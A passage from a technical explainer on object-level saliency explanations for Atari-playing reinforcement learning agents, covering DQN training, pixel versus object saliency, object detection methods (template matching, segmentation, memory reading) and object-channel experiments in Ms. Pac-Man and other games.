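# Explaining game-playing reinforcement learning agents through the objects on the screen

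## What the agent sees and what an explanation of it should do

Explainable reinforcement learning is machine learning research that tries to explain the behaviour of agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to pick actions that bring reward. Many of these agents play video games using a neural network with a million or more adjustable weights. A person watching can see that the agent went left, but cannot tell why from the move or the weights. One family of methods produces a picture of the screen that highlights whatever influenced the decision. Object-level explanation builds that picture from the game's objects, such as ghosts, pellets and ships, instead of from pixels. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2017) proposed the approach at Carnegie Mellon University in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A year later, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) tested it with human participants,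 using the game Ms. Pac-Man, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*.

### From screen to joystick

Most of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, which researchers run in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. According to Plaat (2026) in *Learning to Play*, the common view until 2013 was that neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games. Then Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network design on seven Atari games. It beat all earlier methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. The network received only the video picture, the changes in score, a signal that the game had ended and the set of possible actions, without any rules or list of objects.

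Each raw frame is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Mnih and colleagues turned each frame grey, then shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. They stacked the last four frames because a single frame does not show which way a ghost is moving. The resulting 28,224 numbers go into a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to pick up local patterns and combines those patterns in later layers. The network has one output for each available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Each output is an estimate of the long-run reward from that action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. During training it sometimes acts at random instead, so that it also tries actions it does not yet rate highly.

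A few terms recur throughout the subject. The *state* s is what the agent receives at one step, here the stack of frames. The *action* a is a joystick move or button press, and the *reward* r is the change in score that follows. A *policy* is the rule that leads from states to actions, or to a probability for each action. The *discounted return* adds up all rewards from a given step onward, with later ones counting for less:

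Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The *Q-value*, Q(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The agent's network estimates this value.

Mnih and colleagues called their agent a deep Q-network, or DQN. Training adjusts the network's weights to narrow the gap between its current estimate, Q(s,a), and a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′). The target is the reward received, r, plus the highest estimated value of any action in the next state s′, discounted by γ. The network therefore learns partly from its own estimates of future reward.

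This tends to overestimate values, because the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to err upward and the errors feed back into later targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) found substantial overestimation in some Atari games. It proposed double DQN, which uses the current network to choose the next action and an older copy of the network to value it. This reduced the overestimates and raised scores in several games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) points out that the two copies remain correlated and some overestimation persists. An explanation built from Q-values therefore describes what the network computes, which can differ from what the move is really worth.

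DQN and double DQN are value-based agents. *SPOTting the Future* (2026) distinguishes them from policy-based agents, which learn action probabilities directly, and actor-critic agents, which combine the two approaches. In an actor-critic agent, one part of the network (the actor) outputs a probability for each action and another (the critic) estimates the value of the current state, so there are two outputs to explain. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) mapped which parts of the screen affected each output in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, and found that the regions affecting the actor were generally very different from those affecting the critic.

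### The rules of Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze and tries to eat everything in it except the ghosts. The character starts with three lives, tracked by icons in the lower left corner of the screen. The point values below are for the Atari 2600 version, as listed in Arcade History's *Ms. Pac-Man [Model CX2675]*.

| On the screen | Effect in the game | Points |
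|---|---|---|
| Dot, or pellet | Eating the last one opens a new maze | 10 |
| Power pellet ("energy pill") | Turns the ghosts blue for a short time | 50 |
| Ghost, normal colour | Costs a life on contact | none |
| Ghost, blue | Ms. Pac-Man can eat it | 200, 400, 800, then 1,600 |
| Cherry | Drifts through the maze as a bonus | 100 |
| Wall | Blocks movement; gaps at the sides serve as escape tunnels | none |

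These rules complicate any explanation in two ways. Touching a ghost does not take away points, so the agent can learn that ghosts are dangerous only from the future reward it loses. A ghost can also change from a threat into a target worth up to 1,600 points, and only its colour shows the change, so an explanation that treats ghosts as always bad will sometimes be wrong.

What the agent maximises may also differ from the score on the screen. Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards during training, counting each gain as 1 and each loss as −1, so that they could use the same settings for every game. This makes a dot and a blue ghost equally rewarding. Li and colleagues dropped this clipping because it hides the differences between objects.

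An agent learns only to maximise reward, but a human observer who knows the rules is tempted, as Iyer and colleagues remark, to see it as seeking food and avoiding ghosts. Such readings can be misleading. Greydanus and colleagues watched an agent play Pong, a table-tennis game, and thought it was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen before shooting at the top. But their maps of what affected the agent's output suggested that, while the ball approached, hardly anything mattered except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent. That conclusion is itself an interpretation of a map, but an agent can succeed with a fixed routine. The Farama Foundation, which documents the Arcade Learning Environment, warns that Atari games are deterministic and that an agent can score highly by memorising a sequence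 of actions and ignoring the screen.

### Pixel saliency and its limits

The oldest way to find out what on the screen mattered comes from image classification. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to know which pixels of a photograph led a network to its label. If the score for a label were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the weights would explain it, because a pixel with a large weight has a large effect on the score. A deep network is far from a weighted sum overall, but close to any one image it behaves approximately like one, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight.

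Li and colleagues carried this over to game-playing agents. For the chosen action a, and for states s close to the current screen s₀,

Q(s,a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s,a)/∂s at s₀.

Here s lists the pixel values, w lists one weight per pixel, wᵀs is the sum of each pixel value times its weight, and b is a constant that makes the two sides equal at s₀. Each weight is the derivative of the Q-value with respect to its pixel. If a pixel's weight is 0.02, making that pixel one unit brighter raises the Q-value by about 0.02. A single backward pass through the network computes all the weights. Simonyan and colleagues shaded each pixel by the absolute value of its weight to produce a *pixel saliency map*.

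Such maps take little compute to produce and have an exact meaning, yet people struggle to learn anything from them. Li and colleagues show one for a Ms. Pac-Man screen on which a double DQN agent chose to go right. It highlights a vague region of the maze. A viewer can guess roughly where the important pixels are, but not which objects they belong to, let alone why the agent should go right.

One problem is that the approximation holds only for small changes, whereas people ask about large ones, such as what the agent would do if a ghost were not there. Removing the ghost changes a whole patch of pixels at once, and the weights do not reliably predict the effect. Greydanus and colleagues add that changing an image in the direction of the derivative tends to produce one unlike any real image, so the map can describe the agent's response to a screen that never occurs. Where a map keeps the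 sign of a weight, the sign refers to making a pixel brighter or darker, not to whether the object drawn there is good or bad for the agent.

The usual alternative is to perturb the image, which means changing part of it, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. Greydanus and colleagues blur one small patch of the screen after another. They chose this method because they found derivative-based maps of agents generally poor.

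*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain. Of these, 176 explain an agent's policy as a whole, 90 explain single actions and 13 explain sequences of play. Among the works on single actions, 54 rank the features of the state by importance, and 32 of those use saliency maps. Fifteen of the 32 build an attention mechanism into the network, ten perturb the image and seven use derivatives. The ten include both Carnegie Mellon papers, and only one other, by Anderson and colleagues (2020), also perturbs whole objects. Saulières notes that saliency maps are limited to states in the form of an image.

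### Objects as input and objects as explanation

People explain their moves in a game by referring to objects, such as a ghost they were trying to get away from, rather than the brightness of pixels. Li and colleagues argue that to produce an explanation people can follow, "we need to focus on object level like humans do". Their object saliency map therefore shades each object according to how much the Q-value changes when that object is removed from the screen.

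It is plausible that people do better with an object saliency map than with a pixel map, but these two papers give little evidence for it. Both compare the two kinds of map only by looking at example images. Participants in the 2018 experiment saw either object saliency maps or plain screenshots, and none saw a pixel map.

The two papers also use objects to improve the agent's play, which is easy to confuse with using them to explain its decisions. In River Raid, a shooting game, enemy ships and fuel vessels have opposite effects on the player, and an agent that starts from raw pixels has to learn the difference. Li and colleagues help by adding object channels, extra image layers that mark where each type of object is. An object saliency map, by contrast, explains a decision to a person in terms of objects, and the agent need not have received any object information. The Ms. Pac-Man map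 printed in both papers, for example, comes from an agent described as a double DQN, not from the object-sensitive version, called O-DDQN.

A higher score with object channels is not evidence that a map of the agent's decisions is correct or readable. A map with neatly shaded ghosts also does not show that the network represents ghosts as such. The outlines come from the researchers' choice of what to count as an object, and the shading records how the output changes when the pixels inside an outline change.

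### Faithfulness and usefulness

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers do not agree on what saliency maps are for or how they relate to the questions users ask, and that this undermines attempts to evaluate them. Two standards still recur in the literature. An explanation should accurately describe a model's inner workings, and users should be able to understand it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) take both standards from an earlier survey's definition of explainability in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*.

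Accuracy in this sense is called *faithfulness*. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical image analysis, defines a faithful explanation as one that picks out every image region that substantially influences the model's output, and no others. Looking at a map is not enough to tell whether it is faithful. The same study cites earlier tests in which some saliency methods proved insensitive to the model's parameters, so a map could look sensible while having little to do with the network it was meant to describe. A check on faithfulness has to involve the agent itself, for instance through an intervention, which deliberately changes the game or the image to see whether the agent responds as the map implies.

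*Usefulness* depends on what a person can do with the explanation. Iyer and colleagues lean towards this standard when they define transparency as a quality of an interface that helps an operator comprehend an agent's intent, plans and reasoning. Usefulness is separate from accuracy, and an explanation can have one without the other. A pixel saliency map reports the derivative exactly but may not help a viewer understand the agent. A fluent story about a hungry Ms. Pac-Man and a nearby cherry may satisfy viewers even if it is false of the agent. Usefulness therefore needs its own evidence, which is often missing. Of the 238 works that Saulières counts as squarely within the field, only 55 include a user study.

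The main test of an explanation's usefulness is whether people who see it with a stretch of play can predict what the agent will do next. Iyer and colleagues chose this task because it requires a deeper causal understanding than their other one, in which people judged whether a saliency map belonged to a clip they had just watched. But anyone who knows Ms. Pac-Man can often guess the next turn unaided, so correct predictions are evidence for an explanation only if people who saw it made more of them than people who saw the plain screen. The 2018 experiment included this comparison and showed no overall gain.

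Towers and colleagues question whether an agent's next action is the right thing to ask people about. Training rewards an agent for what it collects over a whole game, and two agents with different goals can take the same turn at the same junction. In their study, they asked people to identify the agent's goal instead.

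## Finding the objects in a frame

Object channels and object saliency maps both start from a list of the objects in the frame, with each object's type and the pixels it covers. A separate program must produce this list from the image. Li and colleagues used template matching, an old computer-vision technique that needs no training. Iyer and colleagues kept it for the Ms. Pac-Man experiment because it is easy to implement and performs well.

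### Template matching

A template is a small image of one object, such as a ghost. Li and colleagues made the templates for each game by hand. The program lays a template over the top left corner of the frame and scores how similar the template is to the patch beneath it. It then moves the template by one pixel and repeats this until it has covered the frame. If the frame is W pixels wide and H high, and the template is w wide and h high, this gives (W − w + 1) × (H − h + 1) scores. A 10 by 10 template on a full Atari frame gives 151 × 201 = 30,351 scores.

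If the frame holds exactly one copy of the object, the position with the best score is its location. A maze holds many identical dots, so the program has to keep every position whose score passes a threshold, then merge neighbouring positions that belong to the same dot. If the threshold is too strict, the program misses objects that differ slightly from the template, and if it is too loose, the program reports objects that are not there. Li and colleagues do not give the threshold they used.

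They tried three scores from OpenCV, an open-source library of computer-vision programs. The simplest adds up the squared differences between the template T and the frame I:

R(x,y) = Σ [T(x′,y′) − I(x+x′, y+y′)]²

Here (x,y) is the position of the template's top left corner, and the sum runs over all the template's pixels (x′,y′). A perfect match scores 0.

Li and colleagues settled on the normalised correlation coefficient, which compares the pattern of light and dark instead of the brightness itself. The program subtracts the template's average brightness from each of its pixels, which gives T′, and does the same for the patch of the frame, which gives I′. The score is then

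R(x,y) = Σ T′(x′,y′) · I′(x+x′, y+y′) / √( Σ T′(x′,y′)² · Σ I′(x+x′, y+y′)² )

and lies between −1 and 1, with 1 for a perfect match. This is the formula in the library's own documentation, OpenCV's *Object Detection*. The 2017 paper prints its correlation formulas differently, with each product squared before the sum. That is probably a misprint, since the experiments ran on OpenCV. Squaring would remove the minus signs, and a patch with light and dark swapped would score as high as a perfect match.

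For example, a template of four pixels might have brightness 8 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 8 in the bottom row. Its average is 5, so T′ is 3, −3, −3, 3. The table compares the template with four patches.

| Patch of the frame | Top row | Bottom row | Squared difference | Normalised correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Same pattern, brighter | 10, 4 | 4, 10 | 16 | 1 |
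| Another object hides one pixel | 8, 2 | 2, 2 | 36 | 0.58 |
| Light and dark swapped | 2, 8 | 8, 2 | 144 | −1 |

For the patch with the hidden pixel, the average is 3.5 and I′ is 4.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1.5. The products with T′ add up to 18, and 18 divided by √(36 × 27) is 0.58.

The second row shows that a change in overall brightness does not lower the score. This is a strength of the coefficient, but it also means that on a grey image two ghosts with the same outline can match the same template equally well, whatever their colour. On a colour image, OpenCV adds the coefficient's sums across the red, green and blue channels, so a ghost that turns blue usually scores lower against the old template.

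### How many objects the templates found

To test the method, Li and colleagues picked 100 random frames from each of five games, labelled the objects by hand and compared their labels with the program's output. *Precision* is the share of reported objects that are actually in the frame, and *recall* is the share of objects in the frame that the program reports.

| Game | Types of object | Precision | Recall |
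|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Bank Heist | 3 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Space Invaders | 3 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| River Raid | 4 | 1.0 | 0.88 |

The program never reported an object that was not there, but it missed about one in eight objects in River Raid and one in twelve in Ms. Pac-Man. These figures pool all types of object, so they are hard to interpret for Ms. Pac-Man, where dots far outnumber ghosts. In a frame with 100 dots and four ghosts, a program that found every dot and no ghosts would still find 96% of the objects.

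A missed object affects every later step. If the program misses a ghost, the object channel holds zeros where the screen image shows a ghost, so the agent's two inputs conflict. The ghost gets no shading in the saliency map, because the program cannot remove an object it has not found. A viewer cannot tell this ghost from one that had no influence on the decision. Any sentence a program writes from the map will also omit the ghost.

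Li and colleagues do not report which objects the program missed, but Atari graphics suggest some likely causes. When a ghost passes over a dot or over Ms. Pac-Man, the patch no longer looks like the template, as in the example with the hidden pixel. Ms. Pac-Man also opens and closes her mouth and faces different ways, and a single template fits only one pose. Ghosts that turn blue may need their own template, and the researcher then has to decide whether they are a separate type. If they share a type with ordinary ghosts, the list of objects no longer shows which ghosts are dangerous.

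### Segmentation without templates

Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon, did without templates and divided the frame into regions of similar colour. The algorithm links every pixel to its eight neighbours and gives each link a weight w, the difference in brightness between the two pixels. At first every pixel is a region of its own. The algorithm then goes through the links, starting with the smallest differences, and merges the regions C₁ and C₂ at either end of a link if

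w < min( Int(C₁) + k/|C₁|, Int(C₂) + k/|C₂| ).

|C| is the number of pixels in a region. Int(C) is the region's internal variation, measured as the largest difference among the links that hold it together when the algorithm uses the smallest differences possible. The constant k makes small regions merge more readily than large ones. Sundar set it to 300, so an evenly coloured region of 10 pixels tolerates a difference of up to 30 brightness levels at its border, and one of 100 pixels a difference of up to 3. Both regions have to pass the test, which keeps a large, even background from swallowing the objects on it. On colour frames the condition must hold for red, green and blue separately. Sundar also smoothed the frame slightly beforehand (with a smoothing parameter of 0.2) and afterwards merged any region smaller than 5 pixels into a neighbour.

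This method works on a new game without any preparation. It also handles new poses and colours, because it does not compare objects with stored pictures. But it can split a two-coloured character into two regions, or merge two touching objects of the same colour into one. The regions also have no names, although Sundar's program for describing saliency maps in words needs labels such as "pellet" and "cherry". The thesis does not explain how the regions get these labels. It illustrates the segmentation with a frame from Space Invaders but does not report precision or recall.

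Both publications report the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, but Iyer and colleagues describe template matching and Sundar describes segmentation, so it is not entirely clear which method outlined the objects that people saw.

### Reading the console's memory

The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, and the emulator lets researchers read them. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) used this in *OCAtari* to list the type, position, size and colour of each object in more than 40 games without analysing the image. To find out what each byte stands for, they had people, random agents and trained agents play while a second program tracked the objects by their colours. They then looked for bytes whose values changed along with the objects' positions. They also altered bytes and watched what changed on the screen. Reading the memory was on average 50 times faster than finding the objects by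 colour, which saves a lot of time when an agent trains on millions of frames.

Delfosse and colleagues checked the memory-based list against the colour-based one and counted an object as found if its centre was within 5 pixels in both. With a trained DQN agent playing, precision averaged 89% and recall 92% across the games. For Ms. Pac-Man, recall was 99% but precision only 72%. Much of the shortfall in precision comes from flicker and overlap rather than decoding errors. The ghosts can blink, and the memory still holds a ghost's position when the current frame does not show it. Similar mismatches occur in many games when the screen freezes after the player dies.

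Listing a ghost that is not visible in the current frame helps a program that follows ghosts over time. It can mislead in an explanation of an agent that receives only pixels, because a ghost cannot influence the agent through a frame in which it is absent. But the agent receives four frames at once, and the ghost may be visible in an earlier one. An explanation that relies only on the objects visible in the latest frame could therefore overlook a ghost that affected the decision.

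The method has gaps of its own. Its recall was only 48% in Gopher, and the memory of Ms. Pac-Man contains no description of the maze. It also doesn't work outside an emulator, for example on a robot with a camera.

### Detectors that learn

Neural networks can also learn to find objects without labelled examples. SPACE divides the frame into a grid and learns whether each cell contains an object, where it is and what it looks like. Slot attention splits the image among a fixed number of slots, ideally one per object. Both learn by reconstructing the frame. This kind of training works less well for small objects, because a network can reproduce nearly all of a Pong screen correctly while leaving out the ball.

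In *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (2022), Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues added two clues to the training. Because objects tend to move, the researchers identified which pixels had moved between frames and trained the networks to place objects there. They also trained the networks to represent an object in similar ways from one frame to the next, because objects persist. Over eight Atari games, this raised SPACE's F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 38% to 85%. Slot attention rose from 4% to 95% on a different measure, which compares how pixels are grouped into objects. With only one labelled example of each type, a simple classifier using the improved SPACE named 65% of the objects correctly. The drawback is a bias towards moving objects, which is a problem in a game with many stationary dots.

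The same study shows how much detection errors can hurt play. Agents trained to play Pong from perfect object positions scored 20 on average, close to the maximum of 21. When the researchers replaced the perfect positions with SPACE's, without retraining the agents, the average fell to −21, the worst possible result. With the improved version of SPACE, the average was −11. These agents received only the list of objects. The agents of Li and colleagues also receive the screen image, so a missed object should hurt their play less, but a saliency map still depends on the detected objects alone.

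A little human labelling can replace training on the game. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) used two existing networks, SAM2 and Cutie, which can follow an object through a video once a person has outlined it in a few frames, here 6 to 12 per game. The networks consistently found all the objects that matter for decisions in only 13 of 26 Atari games, and Ms. Pac-Man was not among them. In those 13 games, adding Cutie's object information raised the agent's average score from 148% to 186% of the human level. In the other 13, the score rose only from 81% to 83%. The two groups contain different games, so detection may not fully explain the difference.

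### General vision models

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, need neither templates nor outlines. A user can ask for a list of the objects in a frame, with a name and a box for each. *See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) tested this on 100 frames each from Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, chosen to include hard cases such as a ball near a corner. Claude 4 Sonnet reached an F-score of 0.72, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.19 and GPT-4o 0.12. Enlarging the frames from the original Atari resolution to 1280 by 720 pixels raised Claude's score on Space Invaders from 0.35 to 0.75.

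Baghel and Chopra also had each model play with and without the list of objects it had produced. In Space Invaders, the list raised Claude's score from 80 to 150 but cut GPT-4o's from 130 to 65, so a poor list can be worse than none. Each score is an average of only two runs.

Newer models are better at recognising what is on the screen. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) included 20 multiple-choice questions about visible objects, such as how many fish there are or whether the player is to the left of a target. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all of them correctly on every attempt. GPT-5.4 got 91% right, and Claude Opus 4.6 got between 61% and 65%. Mistakes still occurred during play. For example, GPT-5.4 reported that no shark was visible when a white one was on the screen. The questions do not test whether a model can outline an object, and a program needs that outline to remove the object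 from the frame.

### What counts as an object

In all these methods, people decide what counts as an object by choosing which templates to cut out, how small a region may be, which bytes to decode or what to outline. Their choices differ, even for the same game. Li and colleagues mention walls among the objects of Ms. Pac-Man. *OCAtari* defines objects as small elements, relative to the agent, with which it can interact, so the maze is part of the background. Zhang and colleagues labelled only two objects in the game.

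What counts as an object determines what can appear in an explanation. A wall treated as background is never shaded, even though it may be what stops Ms. Pac-Man from fleeing left. Treating the wall as an object creates a different problem, because removing it produces a maze that does not exist in the game.

How the program groups objects also affects the explanation. In the prompts that Baghel and Chopra print for Breakout, the bricks appear as a single wall in a list of 7 objects and as separate blocks in a list of 110. In Ms. Pac-Man, if the program removes one pellet from a row, the agent can still eat the others, and the Q-value may hardly change. If it removes the whole row, the agent may lose its reason for going that way. A map that treats the pellets separately could therefore shade all of them faintly, while a map that treats the row as one object could show a strong influence.

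*OCAtari* has a setting that leaves out the score display, which does not affect the ghosts or pellets. But some trained agents react to the score display, and a map that does not count it as an object cannot show this.

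## Giving the objects to the agent

A list of the objects in a frame can help the agent as well as the person watching it. Li and colleagues turned the list into extra layers of the network's input image. Later researchers gave the agent only the objects instead of the image, and some also replaced the neural network with rules or short programs that a person can read.

### Object channels

A colour image enters a network as three layers of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. An object channel is an extra layer of the same width and height, with a 1 at every pixel that belongs to an object of a given type and a 0 everywhere else. Each type has its own channel, so the six types that Li and colleagues used in Ms. Pac-Man add six layers.

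In the small maze below, each character stands for one pixel. P is Ms. Pac-Man, G is a ghost, # is a wall and the full stops are dots.

```
Screen          Ghost channel    Dot channel
. . . G .       0 0 0 1 0        1 1 1 0 1
# # . # .       0 0 0 0 0        0 0 1 0 1
P . . . .       0 0 0 0 0        0 1 1 1 1
```

A second ghost would put another 1 in the ghost channel, not create another channel.

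The agent still receives the last four frames, but the object channels come only from the latest one. They show where a ghost is, but only the frames show which way it is moving. If each frame keeps its three colour layers, the input for Ms. Pac-Man has 12 colour layers and 6 object channels.

With object channels, the network does not have to learn what a ghost looks like, though the channels add no information that isn't already on the screen. An ordinary DQN has to learn filters that respond to ghosts using only the reward, whereas a ghost channel supplies their positions from the first frame.

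### The network and the rewards

The combined layers pass through four convolutional layers. The first two each have 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, the third has 64 filters of 4 by 4, and the fourth has 64 of 3 by 3. After each of the first three, max pooling keeps only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block, which halves the width and height. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before. The first has 512 units, and the second outputs a Q-value for each action.

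Each filter in the first layer covers all the input channels and adds up their weighted values. With 32 filters of size 5 × 5, six object channels therefore add 32 × 5 × 5 × 6 = 4,800 weights to that layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Li and colleagues used the same design for the agents without object channels, so architecture cannot explain a difference in score.

Li and colleagues also divided each reward by the largest one in the game, instead of clipping it as Mnih and colleagues had done, so that different objects would keep different rewards. If the largest is the 1,600 points for a fourth blue ghost, a dot is worth 0.006, a power pellet 0.03, a cherry 0.06 and a first blue ghost 0.125. More valuable objects still bring larger rewards, but the dots that fill most of the maze now bring very small ones. Li and colleagues list this change among their general settings,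 so they presumably also used it for the agents without channels.

### The 2017 scores

Li and colleagues trained agents on five games for 10 million frames each and averaged the scores over 50 plays. They added channels to four algorithms: DQN, double DQN, a dueling network and A3C. A dueling network estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately, then combines them into Q-values. A3C is an actor-critic method that trains several copies of the agent in parallel. Each cell shows the score without channels and then with them.

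| Algorithm | Freeway | River Raid | Space Invaders | Bank Heist | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 26.9 → 27.1 | 5,418 → 5,823 | 1,537 → 1,528 | 183 → 193 | 1,503 → 1,593 |
| Double DQN | 29.3 → 29.6 | 10,324 → 10,613 | 2,567 → 2,585 | 987 → 978 | 2,029 → 2,453 |
| Dueling network | 21.5 → 21.8 | 16,983 → 18,752 | 5,893 → 5,923 | 1,056 → 1,098 | 1,614 → 1,827 |
| A3C | 30.3 → 30.7 | 12,312 → 13,215 | 23,242 → 24,027 | 956 → 1,023 | 617 → 829 |

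The gains were largest in Ms. Pac-Man, where double DQN, the best algorithm for that game, improved by 21%. They were only about 1% in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Li and colleagues suggest that channels help more when a game has more types of object, and Ms. Pac-Man has six types while Freeway has two. Freeway also left less room for improvement, since later agents reach only about 34 points.

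The version with channels scored slightly lower in two of the 20 comparisons, DQN in Space Invaders and double DQN in Bank Heist. Li and colleagues write in their results that the object-sensitive agents did better in most of the games, but elsewhere they write that all of these agents did better. Iyer and colleagues repeated the stronger claim in 2018. It holds for each algorithm overall, since each scored higher with channels in at least four games, but not for every game.

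The table doesn't show how much scores vary across training runs. Averaging over 50 plays evens out luck within the games, but two networks that start from different random weights can end up playing at different levels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how large this variation can be. Three pixel-based agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man with a different algorithm averaged 3,174 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2,792 to 3,637. That interval is 845 points wide, about twice the 424 points that channels added to double DQN.

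The individual gains are therefore uncertain, but the pattern across the table is harder to attribute to chance. If channels made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, 18 or more of the 20 would favour channels only about once in 5,000 tries. The count doesn't rule out other causes, such as the new agents being tuned more carefully than the old ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents with channels stayed ahead after all the agents levelled off at about 2 million frames, so their advantage in that game was more than faster early learning.

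### Where the two agents differed

Li and colleagues also compared the decisions of double DQN and O-DDQN, the version with object channels. The two agents chose the same action in 98% of 1,000 states drawn at random from a person's game of Ms. Pac-Man.

In one of the remaining states, a ghost is to the left of Ms. Pac-Man. The person moved right to get away, and O-DDQN also chose right. Double DQN chose left, towards the ghost and a dot. According to its object saliency map, the dot influenced the decision and the ghost did not. Li and colleagues conclude that O-DDQN had recognised the ghost and double DQN had missed it.

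Li and colleagues print two more disagreements, in which neither agent makes an obvious mistake. In one, double DQN goes right and O-DDQN goes up, each towards nearby dots and away from a ghost below. In the other, O-DDQN heads for the tunnel at the right edge of the maze, while double DQN goes down towards dots further away. They do not report how many of the 20 or so disagreements favoured O-DDQN, so the earlier ghost example shows a possible benefit of channels but not how common it is.

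One agent can score 21% higher than another even when they agree 98% of the time, because a single wrong turn beside a ghost can lose a life and the points the agent would have gone on to collect. The states used to measure agreement also came from a person's game. Agents that play for themselves get into other situations, where they may disagree more often.

### Agents that receive only objects

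O-DDQN still receives the screen image, so its decisions can depend on anything in it, including details that have nothing to do with the game. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues removed everything except the objects. They trained their agents for 40 million frames with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and tried several ways of presenting the objects:

- *Object masks* keep the picture inside a rectangle around each object and blank out the rest.
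- *Binary masks* turn each rectangle plain white, which leaves only its position and size.
- *Planes* give each type of object its own binary layer. These are object channels without the picture, but they cover the last four frames and so also show movement.
- A *property list* contains numbers such as each object's position and size, with no image at all.

They then tested the trained agents, without further training, on altered versions of the games. The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the scores.

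| Game | Screen image | Object masks | Planes | Property list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 7,188 | 1,697 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 168 | 435 | 264 | 73 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 7,954 | 3,934 |
| River Raid, new colours | 393 | 7,674 | 7,995 | 3,583 |
| River Raid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,932 | 3,063 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | −4 | 20 | 12 | −21 |
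| Freeway | 32 | 33 | 33 | 30 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, agents given planes scored more than twice as high as agents given the screen image, and the confidence intervals are far apart. This gain is much larger than in 2017, although the algorithm, training length and use of four frames all differ. Agents given binary masks scored 4,833, even though the masks show both ghosts and cherries as white boxes. Agents given the property list did worst, possibly because a list of coordinates makes it harder to learn where objects are relative to one another.

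The agents with object planes did well in Ms. Pac-Man even though their input left out the walls. The maze is the same in every game of the first level, so an agent can learn by trial and error where it can turn. That knowledge is useless in a new maze, and the score fell from 7,188 to 264. The missing walls cannot be the whole reason, because the scores of the agents with the full screen image also dropped sharply. River Raid gives clearer evidence that masking can hurt performance. The objects do not include the river banks, and when the researchers straightened the river, the agents with object planes lost 63% of their score, while those with the screen image lost only 15%.

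Changes of colour had the opposite effect. New colours in River Raid ruined the performance of agents with the screen image but made no difference to agents with planes, whose input contains no colour. This robustness depends on a detector that still finds the objects. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues took the objects from *OCAtari*, which can read their positions from the console's memory. A detector that uses templates cut from the original colours might no longer find them. Agents with planes also failed one visual test, in the maze game Amidar, where replacing the pictures of the enemies with pigs cut their score from 526 to 108. Agents with the screen image stayed at about 555.

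A person can easily cross the road in Freeway when the cars stop, but every version of the agent did badly. All of them had apparently learned to time their moves to the usual traffic.

### What the channels leave hidden

Object channels change the network's input but do not make its calculations easier to follow. The first layer mixes the ghost channel with the dots and the colours in weighted sums, and the units in later layers have no names. The design does not force the network to use the ghost channel, and a person cannot tell from the weights how much a ghost contributed to a particular move. The same is true of agents that receive only planes, even though everything in their input has a name.

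*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) argues that an agent needs both interpretable inputs and an interpretable way of selecting actions, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

The reverse problem arises when the selector is readable but its inputs have no names. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trained decision trees to imitate neural agents in Ms. Pac-Man. The trees branch on 16 features that a convolutional network extracts from the screen. A person can follow each branch, but a test on the value of feature 7 does not identify a game object such as a ghost or a dot.

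### Policies that a person can read

People can directly inspect a policy that combines named objects with a readable selector. Such a policy replaces the neural agent, so it does not explain an already trained network.

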